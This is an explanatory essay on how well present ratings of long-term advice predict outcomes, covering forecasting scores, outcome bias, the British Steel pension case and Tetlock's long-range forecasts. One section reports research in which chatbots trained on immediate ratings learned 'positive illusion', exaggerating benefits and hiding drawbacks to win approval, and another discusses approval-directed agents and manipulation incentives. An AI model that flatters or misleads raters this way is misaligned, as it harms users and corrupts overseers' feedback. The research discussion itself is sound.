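# How well present judgments of long-term advice predict its eventual outcomes

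## How to measure whether a rating predicts an outcome

Long-term advice is advice whose consequences take years to appear, such as how to hold a pension, whether to have an operation or which policy a government should adopt. People judge it much sooner. For example, a 40-year-old client can rate a meeting with a retirement adviser the same afternoon, but she won't learn what the advice was worth for about thirty years. Her score is an *immediate rating*, a judgment of advice made before anyone knows its consequences. The *outcome* is what the advice brought about, compared with what would have happened without it, and the *horizon* is the time between the advice and the measurement of that outcome. Because outcomes come so late, firms, hospitals, governments and AI developers often reward advisers based on immediate ratings instead. Whether this is sensible depends on how well the ratings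 predict the outcomes.

Different judgments of the same advice can disagree widely, as they did with the British Steel Pension Scheme. The scheme guaranteed its members an income in retirement. After its sponsor ran into financial trouble, some 7,834 members gave up the guarantee for an individual pot of invested money around the time of the 2017 restructuring. About 95% of them had first seen a regulated adviser, according to *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022) by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the advisers, estimates in *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024) that 46% of the advice was unsuitable. Many clients could not tell whether their advice was bad. One wrote in a survey, "not sure if I had bad advice or not". The FCA also calculated that some 1,744 of the people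 who received unsuitable advice lost no money by it.

### Three different tasks

Forecasting an event, judging someone else's advice and rating a consultation are separate tasks, but people often cite evidence about one as if it were conclusive about the others.

A forecaster estimates how likely share prices are to fall next year, while a judge of financial advice decides whether a particular client, given her debts and health, should hold shares at all. The judge may do this well without being good at forecasting, since much sound financial advice, such as spreading money across investments and keeping fees low, is sound because nobody can forecast the market. So a finding that experts forecast badly does not show that they cannot tell good advice from bad. A client who rates a consultation reports whether the adviser listened, explained things and put her at ease. She is the best authority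 on that, but whether her satisfaction is related to her income at seventy is a separate question.

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a weather forecast's consistency (the forecast matches what the forecaster believes), quality (it matches the weather) and value (it makes someone who uses it better off). An accurate forecast that changes nobody's plans has quality but no value. For advice, value is the right one to measure, but it is also the hardest.

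### Validity, calibration and the Brier score

*Validity* is the correlation (r) between ratings of advice and the advice's later outcomes. It ranges from −1 to 1. At r = 0, the ratings and outcomes have no linear relationship, though they may be related in some other way. At r = 1, a rising straight line predicts every outcome exactly from its rating. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the ratings account for, so ratings with r = 0.2 account for only 4%.

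When judges state probabilities, we can also measure their *calibration*, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events occur. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated judge calls 70% likely should happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities or ratings to what turns out true or good than to what does not. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

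Suppose a firm gives ten pieces of advice. Four of the first five leave the client better off, and none of the last five do. Four judges state beforehand how likely each piece is to succeed.

| Judge | First five | Other five | Brier score | Calibration error | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0 | none |
| Sharp | 80% | 0% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Timid | 60% | 40% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
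| Backwards | 0% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.64 | −0.82 |

The flat judge is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between two pieces of advice. The timid judge sorts the advice exactly as well as the sharp one but understates the difference, so it has the same validity but a worse Brier score. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues split the Brier score into calibration error and refinement, which measures how cleanly a judge's categories separate events from non-events. Lower refinement scores are better, and in the table the flat judge has 0.24 while the other three have 0.08. The backwards judge scores as well as the sharp one because refinement, unlike validity, ignores the direction of the sorting.

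For most immediate ratings, we can measure only validity and discrimination, because calibration and Brier scores require probabilities. A client's rating of nine out of ten, for example, is not a probability.

The Brier score rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe, whereas a satisfaction rating can reward an adviser for sounding sure of a plan she doubts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to "play the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p and states f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on f, and the first is smallest when f equals p, so the forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by stating p.

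A score means little without a *baseline*, a simple rule that a judge must beat to show skill. Brier used an older scale that runs to 2 because he counted "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scores must be halved to match the scale now in common use. He scored ten actual forecasts of rain at 0.19, or 0.095 when halved. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 when halved, so the forecasts beat this baseline and showed some skill.

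When events are rare, the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Tetlock and colleagues asked 42 questions about whether a given country (or, in some cases, a terrorist group) would become a declared nuclear power within 25 years, and the answer was yes five times. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and always predicting "no change" scores 0.12. Always forecasting the true base rate scores about 0.10, though nobody could have known that rate in advance. A forecaster who scored 0.12 would look much better than one who always said 50%, but no better than one who always predicted no change. Pension advice has a similar baseline, because the FCA told advisers in guidance to assume that leaving a guaranteed scheme would be unsuitable in most cases. An adviser whose clients do no better than they would by staying has added nothing to that rule.

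### An outcome is a comparison

To judge whether a retired steelworker was well advised to exchange a pension for a pot that now holds £400,000, we have to compare the pot with the pension given up. Under the FCA's compensation rules, the adviser's firm calculates how much money the pot would need to match the old pension, and compares that with what the pot holds.

Even here, where scheme rules set out the alternative, the result depended on which scheme the client was assumed to have joined and when the loss was calculated. A member who stayed could have gone into a successor scheme or into the Pension Protection Fund, a safety net that typically pays somewhat less. The FCA's *Consumer redress scheme for unsuitable advice* (2022) told firms to use whichever scheme the client's file suggested they would have joined. If the file didn't show this, firms were to use the successor scheme, because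 two-thirds of members had chosen it. The date of the calculation mattered more. When independent experts reviewed one early batch of cases, 47 of the 166 clients with unsuitable advice (28%) had lost nothing. In the later compensation scheme, the share was 70%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the FCA attributes the rise to changing economic conditions, which had made a guaranteed income cheaper to buy. Not everyone accepts the result; according to the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *Summary of the Final Report*, steelworkers have not got back to the position they would have been in without the unsuitable advice.

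The calculation also depends on what investors expect in the years ahead, so for a client who has not yet retired, the 2024 "outcome" is partly a forecast.

Most advice is harder to evaluate because no document records what would have happened without it. Researchers can compare groups of people who did and did not get the advice, ideally assigned at random, to estimate its average effect with a margin of error. Measuring validity therefore takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 190 pairs of ratings and outcomes. A study of retirement advice must also wait thirty years for the outcomes.

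### Good advice that ends badly

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave people the case of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. He can expect ten more years without surgery and 13.8 with it (0.92 × 15, counting death from the operation as zero years). On these numbers the operation is a reasonable choice, even though some patients who choose it will die from it.

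The experimenters told participants that the physician went ahead and that the operation either succeeded or failed and the man died. They asked participants to rate the quality of the physician's thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The odds were the same in both versions, but the average rating was 0.85 after success and −0.05 after death. Across all seven matched pairs of medical decisions in that first experiment, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after success. This effect is called *outcome bias*, in which the result changes people's view of a decision even though they already know everything the decision-maker knew.

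Only 20 students took part, and each saw both versions of every case, so some remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reran the bypass case with 692 people who each saw one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average when it ended well and 0.68 when it ended badly. The effect held among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count (1.71 against 0.96). Most participants thought that outcomes should count, so the bias seems to be more a principle they hold than a mistake. The study used a single scenario, and no group rated the decision without knowing the result, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

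Results are sometimes useful for judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad outcome as evidence of a bad decision, and that results from many similar cases help in estimating the odds. But we learn nothing from a single death among patients whose risk was known to be 8%.

To test whether a rating predicts an outcome, the rating has to be recorded before the outcome is known. If steelworkers are asked today how good the advice they got in 2017 was, their answers will correlate with how their pensions did, partly because they already know the result. Even a strong correlation would therefore be no evidence of foresight.

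### Advice that nobody followed

Outcomes also tend to exist only for advice that somebody took, and people mostly take advice they rate highly. This cuts the low ratings out of the data, and correlations shrink when one of the two quantities hardly varies. If r is the validity across all advice, and u is the spread of ratings among the followed advice as a fraction of the full spread, then with normally distributed ratings and outcomes the correlation in the remaining data is

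ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Suppose clients follow only the top-rated tenth of advice. Then u, the standard deviation of ratings for the followed advice divided by that for all advice, is about 0.41. A true validity of 0.5 would appear as 0.23, and a true validity of 0.2 would appear as 0.08, which few studies could distinguish from zero. The ratings kept clients from following bad advice, but the data can't show this because the rejected advice has no outcomes to measure.

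The distortion can run the other way. A client who likes her adviser may stick to the plan through a bad year, and if sticking to it improves the outcome, her high rating helped to produce the good result. The correlation is then real but gives little evidence that she could recognise good advice. Alternatively, clients may follow advice they rate poorly only when they have another good reason to, such as a knowledgeable relative who backs it. The low-rated advice whose outcomes can be observed then does unusually well, so validity looks too low and may even look negative.

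The steelworkers' records have gaps of this sort. Most advisers earned a fee only if the client transferred, and the NAO report gives the regulator's estimate that 79% of members who took advice did transfer. The compensation scheme covered members who transferred on advice, but not those who transferred against it. Members who stayed on advice but would have done better to transfer had no claim. Researchers can use these records to estimate how often advice to transfer was bad, but not how well advisers distinguished clients who should transfer from those who should stay.

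### What a weak correlation is worth

Suppose a study avoids all these problems and finds a validity of 0.2. How useful the ratings are then depends on what they are used for, even though 0.2 sounds very small. The simplest use is choosing among existing pieces of advice, and the calculation for that is short.

Assume that ratings and outcomes are normally distributed, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The outcome y of a piece of advice with rating x is then

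y = rx + √(1 − r²) z,

where z is noise unrelated to the rating. Take two pieces of advice at random. The differences between them in rating and in outcome also have correlation r, and the ratings pick the wrong one whenever those differences have opposite signs. Plot the difference in rating against the difference in noise, and every direction from the origin is equally likely. The wrong picks fill two opposite wedges, each of angle arccos(r), out of the full circle. The better piece of advice therefore gets the higher rating with probability

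1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If ratings and outcomes are jointly normal and the correlation between them is 0.2, the higher-rated of two plans has the better outcome 56% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 67%.

If r is the correlation between ratings and outcomes, a piece of advice rated x standard deviations above average has an expected outcome rx standard deviations above average. Picking the top-rated of n candidates therefore raises the expected outcome by r times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which increases with n.

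| Candidates | Expected top rating | Gain at r = 0.2 | Gain at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.62 |

When ratings correlate with outcomes at r = 0.2, the best-rated of a hundred plans does half a standard deviation better than the average plan, on average. If plans differ in what they add to a client's retirement savings with a standard deviation of £50,000, that is an average gain of £25,000. But although the plan has the highest rating of the hundred, its expected outcome is only around the 69th percentile, and there is a 30% chance that it is worse than the average plan. Adding more candidates does not make up for poor ratings. The best-rated of ten plans at r = 0.5 has a better expected outcome than the best-rated of a thousand at r = 0.2.

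So a rating that predicts outcomes only weakly can be well worth using as a filter, if it costs little to collect and the correlation is really above zero. The calculation assumes that the advice existed before anyone rated it, and that the correlation holds among the highest ratings as well as the middle ones. Both assumptions become doubtful once advisers, human or AI, learn to produce whatever raters like, because a correlation measured on earlier advice may not hold for the new advice.

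## Four views of what present judgment can tell

Researchers disagree about how well immediate ratings of long-term advice predict its outcome, and about how much harm it does to reward advisers for those ratings. Sceptics think judging long-term advice is little better than guessing. Moderates think informed people can judge it on some subjects. Other researchers, many of whom work on AI, are more concerned with the effects of rewarding advisers for ratings. Some fear that advisers will win high ratings in ways that leave people worse off. Others think an overseer's present judgment is good enough to reward, and safer to reward than results.

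Tetlock and colleagues call the sceptical position Radical Skepticism and the moderate one Moderate Meliorism. They treat both as ideal types, meaning deliberately simplified versions of what people believe.

### The sceptical view

Tetlock and colleagues reduce Radical Skepticism to four linked claims:

1. Complex societies are so sensitive to small events that a tiny change can send history off course.
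2. Our measurements are too crude, and the world too noisy, for anyone to detect these changes, let alone predict them.
3. Once history has gone off course, nobody can tell whether other forces will pull it back or push it further away.
4. Any apparent skill at long-range forecasting will therefore fade, and luck is the simplest explanation for it.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) uses the sex of the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao as an example of a small event. If the eggs had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody can say how.

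A simple model shows how quickly noise can compound. Suppose that a quantity's values in consecutive years have a correlation of ρ, and that each year's value depends only on the previous year's value and fresh noise. Then even someone who knows today's value exactly cannot predict the value t years ahead with a correlation above ρᵗ. If ρ is 0.9, the limit is 0.35 after ten years and 0.04 after thirty. If retirement incomes behaved like this, a client's rating of her pension advice would barely predict her income at seventy, however good a judge she was.

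The philosopher G. E. Moore raised a similar doubt about choices in 1903, writing that our causal knowledge is "utterly insufficient" to show how the effects of two actions will probably differ, except over a fairly short time (quoted in Tarsney, 2023, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*). His doubt applies directly to advice, because judging its outcome also requires a comparison. But he thought nobody would rely on a forecast that went beyond "a few centuries at most", and advice about a pension falls well within that limit.

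Sceptics sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. Kahneman and Klein call long-term political forecasting "simply impossible", because experts in Tetlock's earlier research did no better at it than newspaper readers. But experts could do no better than newspaper readers and still do better than chance. Tetlock and colleagues say the earlier research did not show that experts were as bad as chance, and that it had no data bearing directly on whether forecasts beyond five years are futile.

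Sceptics also argue that even if chaos leaves the distant future partly predictable, people may never learn to predict it because they find out too late whether they were right.

### Why advisers learn little from long-term results

Klein had spent much of his career studying experts with good intuition, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had mostly studied intuitive mistakes. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, so that there are reliable cues to what will happen. The expert must also have had a good opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". (They call a regular environment "high-validity", but they are describing the world and not the correlation between ratings and outcomes.)

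Neonatal nurses can meet both conditions. Some recognise a dangerous infection before the blood tests come back positive, because they have seen many sick babies and soon learned which ones were infected. A stock-picker fails the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. The two conditions are connected because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

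Long-term advice usually does not meet the feedback condition, even on subjects regular enough to predict. A weather forecaster gets a result every day, but an adviser who starts work at 25, with clients thirty years from retirement, sees her first outcomes at 55. If she stops at 65, she will have seen the results of only her first ten years of advice.

Meanwhile, the adviser gets quick feedback on other things, such as whether she filled in the forms correctly and whether clients come back. Kahneman thinks this sort of success makes professionals overconfident about their long-term judgments, on which feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". He and Klein call the underlying pattern *fractionated expertise*, in which a person is skilled at some parts of a job but not others. A financial analyst, for example, may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but not whether its shares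 are underpriced.

Clear feedback doesn't always cure overconfidence. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, explain why even plentiful experience can mislead. In a *kind* environment, the cases people learn from closely match the cases they will have to judge, and feedback is accurate and plentiful. In a *wicked* environment, the two don't match, because feedback is misleading, selective or missing. Their example is a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue and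 predicted typhoid, and he was always right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them.

Several of the mismatches that Hogarth and colleagues describe also occur in long-term advice. An adviser rarely learns what happened to clients who rejected her plan, just as a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never learns how the others would have performed. Her experience can also be out of date, like that of a manager who doesn't notice that the applicants have changed. If her first clients are retiring now, she is learning about the tax rules and pension products of thirty years ago. More experience may not fix these problems, because the additional cases can be skewed in the same way.

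However, these limits apply to what an adviser can learn from her own career. She can also use mortality tables, clinical trials and other records that cover thousands of people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgments with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. So an adviser with poor intuition about the long term may still give good long-term advice if somebody has already collected data on the outcomes.

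### The moderate view

Meliorists reply that complex systems are less sensitive to small events than sceptics suppose. Some forces push a system back towards a stable state after a disturbance, which makes it predictable for a time. How long this lasts depends on outside shocks, which are often partly predictable too. Meliorists conclude that predictability varies with the subject, the period and the forecaster's skill, so nobody should expect one answer for all long-term advice.

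The simple model of compounding noise can also support them. If ρ is 0.98 instead of 0.9, the limit on the correlation after thirty years is 0.55 instead of 0.04. A small change in the yearly rate at which a quantity shifts has a large effect over a career, and different parts of the same plan may shift at very different rates.

Useful advice also doesn't always require knowing when something will happen. Tetlock and colleagues compare long-range forecasters to structural engineers, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the foundations. If an event has the same probability f each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

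1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A 1% annual risk comes to 26% over thirty years and 63% over a hundred. An adviser can therefore have good reason to tell a client not to keep all her savings in one company's shares, even with no idea when the company will fail. People tend to underestimate how fast such risks add up, so an adviser who does the arithmetic has an advantage even without foresight.

Meliorists also expect groups to do better than individuals. If judges share the same information and make independent random errors, the error variance of the average of n judgments is 1/n that of a single judgment. If judges have different information, a simple average doesn't make full use of what each one knows. Tetlock and colleagues therefore also tried a method that accounts for how far forecasters have moved from the base rate.

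Meliorists admit that experts can all make the same fashionable mistake, and that a shock can make even the best forecasters wrong. Their evidence is mixed. Tetlock and colleagues found that, over horizons of up to 25 years, specialists were better than generalists at forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes.

Evidence like this rarely changes anyone's mind. Tetlock and colleagues complain that sceptics can dismiss any success as a fluke, while Meliorists can blame any failure on small samples or badly trained forecasters. Neither side has said in advance what result would change its view.

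### The distortion view

Other researchers worry more about rewarding advisers for high ratings than about how little the ratings predict. A client who rates advice immediately can't see the outcome, so she rates the outcome she expects. Her expectations depend partly on what the adviser has just told her. An adviser who wants a high rating can therefore either improve the advice or raise the client's expectations, and raising expectations is often easier. If the client then acts on those expectations, she may choose a worse plan than she would have with an adviser who had nothing to gain from the rating.

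For example, £100,000 invested for twenty years grows to about £219,000 at 4% a year and £387,000 at 7%. An adviser who assumes 7% can show a much more attractive plan, even if the investments are the same. The client may rate the plan higher, and may also save less because she believes she will have enough.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make this argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model to produce answers that people rate highly. In a simplified form of their model, the client believes after the conversation that the state of the world is s with probability b(s), while the real probability is p(s). If U(s) is what the plan is worth to her in that state, her rating overstates the plan's expected value by

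Σ [b(s) − p(s)] U(s).

The adviser can increase this sum by making good states seem more likely, without improving the plan. Liang and colleagues call one way of doing this *positive illusion*, in which the adviser exaggerates or invents good points and plays down or omits bad ones. When they trained chatbots on immediate ratings, using a language model in place of human raters, satisfaction rose while the benefit to users fell. In their remedy, hindsight simulation, raters see a simulated outcome before rating the advice.

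Ratings can mislead even when advisers are honest. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, rather than how good it is. They then present weak judgments too assertively, and listeners trust those judgments more than they should. A firm that promotes its highest-rated advisers could therefore promote the most overconfident ones. It could also favour an agreeable adviser who tells a client she can afford to retire at 55 over one who tells her she can't.

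Even if this argument is right, ratings might predict outcomes well until advisers have a reason to seek high ones. But high expectations can help a client stick to a sound plan, and clients can learn to discount promises from people who benefit from making them. The harm from rewarding ratings therefore depends on how easily the adviser can mislead the rater and whether the rater's mistakes change what she does.

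### The sufficiency view

In the 2010s Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for building AI systems that rely on present judgment. In an essay on Arbital, a website that hosts writing on AI alignment, he describes "approval-directed agents", which take whatever action their user would most approve of. The case for rewarding present judgment in this way runs roughly as follows:

1. Recognising gross harm does not require precise judgment.
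2. An adviser that chooses each step by the overseer's present judgment will avoid steps she would reject, such as deceiving her.
3. When her judgment is imprecise, the main cost is usefulness. She may reject good advice that she doesn't understand, or accept advice that is merely mediocre.
4. An adviser rewarded for outcomes has a reason to do whatever raises the measured outcome, including things that nobody would have approved beforehand.

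Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* illustrates the first two premises with an AI system that considers taking apart its user's brain to learn what she wants. Even a system with a crude understanding of people could predict that she would object. The fourth premise also applies to ordinary advisers. If a retirement adviser's pay depended on how contented her clients said they were at seventy, she could earn more by persuading them to expect less from life.

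The timing of the judgment matters a great deal. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains why with an argument from the alignment researcher Abram Demski. If an AI system tries to get a person to evaluate it highly in the future, it has a reason to manipulate her. But if she evaluates its plans now, she would give a low score to a plan to brainwash her, because she hasn't been brainwashed yet.

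Christiano's proposal supports asking someone the adviser has not influenced to judge a proposed step before the adviser takes it. MONA, a more recent method for training AI systems, uses a version of this idea. The proposal doesn't justify most customer ratings. When a client gives a satisfaction score at the end of a meeting, for example, the adviser has already had an hour to influence them.

*Act-based approval-directed agents* defends the basic idea but leaves two problems unsolved. First, a person can't inspect the billions of plans that a capable AI system might consider, so the system would need a learned imitation of her judgment, which could differ from her real judgment. Second, she can't evaluate a plan that relies on ideas she doesn't understand.

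The first premise is weakest for long-term advice. Dissecting someone's brain is obviously harmful, but giving up a guaranteed pension can look sensible at the time, as it did to many of the British Steel members. A better-informed overseer could have rejected much of the unsuitable advice they received, so the case for rewarding present judgment depends heavily on who is judging.

### Four questions that divide the views

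Sceptics and Meliorists disagree most directly about how fast accuracy decays. In the model above, accuracy at thirty years depends on whether ρ is nearer 0.9 or 0.98, and a study lasting a year or two could easily fail to distinguish these values. Only forecasts recorded long ago can show the decay directly.

They also disagree about whether anyone can recognise good advisers early. If skill at short-term advice carries over to long-term advice, a client who couldn't judge a plan could still choose an adviser by her short-term record. Sceptics expect good records to be mostly luck. Among 1,000 advisers who guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one will get all ten right.

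How well ratings predict outcomes also depends on whether their errors are random or systematic. Suppose that a sober plan is really half a point better than a hopeful one, and that each rater's score for each plan has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. One rater will prefer the better plan 57% of the time, and the average of a hundred raters will do so 96% of the time. Now suppose that hopeful promises add one point to every rater's score for the hopeful plan. The average of the hundred raters will then favor the worse plan 96% of the time. Averaging reduces random errors but leaves shared ones, so a shared error decides the result more often. A shared error that added the same amount to every plan's score wouldn't change the ranking.

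The last question is whether ratings still predict outcomes once advisers are trying to raise them. Suppose that a rating is the sum of a plan's quality and its adviser's charm, that the two are unrelated and vary equally, and that only quality affects the outcome. The validity of the ratings, meaning their correlation with outcomes, is then 0.71. If rewarding advisers for high ratings makes them differ three times as much in charm, the validity falls to 0.32. But if every adviser shifts an hour from planning to charm, and all the plans get worse by the same amount, the validity doesn't change. To detect this damage, researchers would have to compare outcomes with and without the reward.

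## How accuracy falls with time in political and economic forecasting

Anyone who rates a long-term plan is partly forecasting how it will turn out. Politics and economics are good fields for studying how the accuracy of such forecasts changes with time, because experts in both have recorded predictions for decades and the results are public. The most famous record is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared political specialists' forecasts with later events.

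### Experts over one to five years

Tetlock asked each specialist about four countries, two in the specialist's own field and two outside it. He asked about 17 questions per country, such as whether the ruling party would lose its majority, keep it or strengthen it. Most questions had three possible answers, and the specialist gave a probability for each. This let Tetlock compare forecasts by specialists in the field with forecasts by experts from other fields, and both with simple baselines.

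Tetlock called forecasts short-term if they looked one or two years ahead. The long-term ones usually looked three to five years ahead, because few longer forecasts had come due by 2005. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reprints the scores in the notes to a review of long-range forecasting. The table converts them to plainer units, using Tetlock's explanation of his scales.

| Forecasters | Horizon | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of variation in outcomes predicted |
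|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Specialists | mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-specialists | 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-specialists | mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

In the short term, specialists were slightly better than non-specialists at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't, but they had no such advantage over the longer term. Both groups did better than chance, since random guesses would predict none of the variation. The 16% and 13% of the variation that specialists predicted correspond to correlations between forecast and event of at most about 0.40 and 0.35.

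The experts in the book did better than random guessing, which gives each of three answers a one-in-three chance. They had much more trouble beating a rule that extrapolated from how often each kind of event had happened before, at least for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Someone who knew these base rates would have gained little by asking an expert about those subjects. Reviewers often confused the two baselines and summarised the book as showing that experts do no better than dart-throwing chimps, a reading that Tetlock and colleagues reject.

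Tetlock has sometimes put the result more strongly. In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, he wrote that his experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, agrees that accuracy fell toward chance, but when he looked up the scores he found a smaller drop than he had assumed.

These scores cover too short a period to show how far accuracy falls over the length of a career. If the typical short-term forecast looked a year and a half ahead and the typical long-term one looked four years ahead, the correlation between forecasts and events fell by about 5% a year for specialists and about 2% for non-specialists. At those rates, after thirty years specialists would keep about a fifth of their original correlation and non-specialists more than half. The difference between the two rates could easily be noise.

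### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people to forecast much further ahead. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions and also estimated the chance that particular borders would move or regions would break away. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. The first group included four specialists on nuclear weapons. The second included 11, as well as nine specialists on secession and border disputes. The rest of both groups were well-educated generalists.

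The researchers avoided questions that were nearly impossible, such as who would be president of the United States in 25 years, or very easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. They wanted questions about changes that happen slowly, have known causes and are uncommon but not extremely rare. The table gives the Brier scores. The baseline is a forecaster who always states the true base rate for each horizon.

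| Subject | Horizon | Baseline | Specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all horizons, specialists on nuclear weapons had an average score of 0.034, against 0.057 for non-specialists (lower is better). On borders, specialists did slightly worse than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

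Error also grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Some growth was inevitable on both subjects, because more countries change over 25 years than over five, and even the best constant forecast scores worse as the chance of an event rises towards 50%. This can't explain the difference between the subjects, since the baseline's error rose by 0.08 on both.

The share of the baseline's error that forecasters removed is a fairer measure of lasting skill. On these rounded scores, the nuclear specialists removed about two-thirds of it at ten years and half at 25. The border forecasters removed about a third at ten years but only an eighth at 25, which would have been little help to anyone choosing between two plans.

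The nuclear specialists did better mainly because they were better at telling which countries were likely to become declared nuclear powers. On average, they gave a 72% chance to countries that did so within 25 years and a 9% chance to those that did not. The non-specialists' averages were 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs the next year, and North Korea tested its first in 2006.

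Nuclear specialists raised fewer false alarms than non-specialists. When specialists put the chance of an event above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate dangers that make their own field look important.

It is less clear why expertise helped on one subject and not the other. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely reason is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has equally reliable principles for predicting when a region will secede. If they are right, a specialist's judgment of a long-term plan deserves more weight when the plan depends on mechanisms that people understand. The hurried conditions are a weaker explanation, because they should have hampered both groups on both subjects.

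Averaging forecasts helped on both subjects, most of all at 25 years. At 5 and 10 years, the method that accounts for how far forecasters had moved from the base rate did better than a simple average, but at 25 years the simple average was slightly better. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialised knowledge explains more of the disagreement between forecasters at shorter horizons, and that by 25 years most of the disagreement is random error.

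### How far to trust the 25-year results

The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They also had to choose from eleven probabilities (0, 10%, 20% and so on), so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to round it to zero or 10%. As a result, 65% of the judgments were zero. This rounding has little effect on Brier scores, but it hides differences between small risks, which matter a lot when the event is a disaster.

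There were very few forecasters and even fewer events. All the nuclear declarations came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The significance test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, but a forecaster who was right about Pakistan in 1988 got credit at both 10 and 25 years. The data therefore contain much less independent evidence than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests. But the specialists' advantage held when the researchers counted only those three countries as hard questions, so it did not come just from ruling out countries like Sweden.

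The scores also depend on which events happened to occur. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' advantage grew slightly. But experts who confidently dismiss a rare disaster will score well in almost any sample that doesn't contain one. On a separate question, specialists in the 1997 group thought it less likely than non-specialists did that anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. No one did between 1997 and 2007, so the specialists scored better (0.01 against 0.06, where lower is better). If someone had, they would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73).

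Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extended them beyond 25 years. On these curves, border forecasts become no better than answering 50% every time just after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists still do much better than that rule after 100 years. These results are weak evidence, because the curves are based on only three horizons and the rule is easy to beat. Always predicting "no change" also beats it whenever fewer than a quarter of the countries change.

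The choice of questions probably matters as much as the horizon. In the Good Judgment Project, a later tournament run by Tetlock's team, most questions looked only one to six months ahead. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, ordinary participants were still roughly at chance about a year before a question closed, while the best participants, called superforecasters, were well above chance and about as accurate as they were four months before closing. Generalists answering questions about nuclear weapons, by contrast, discriminated fairly well even at 25 years. The two studies used different measures and different people, but there is clearly no single figure for how accurate forecasts are after ten years.

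### Recessions, growth and population

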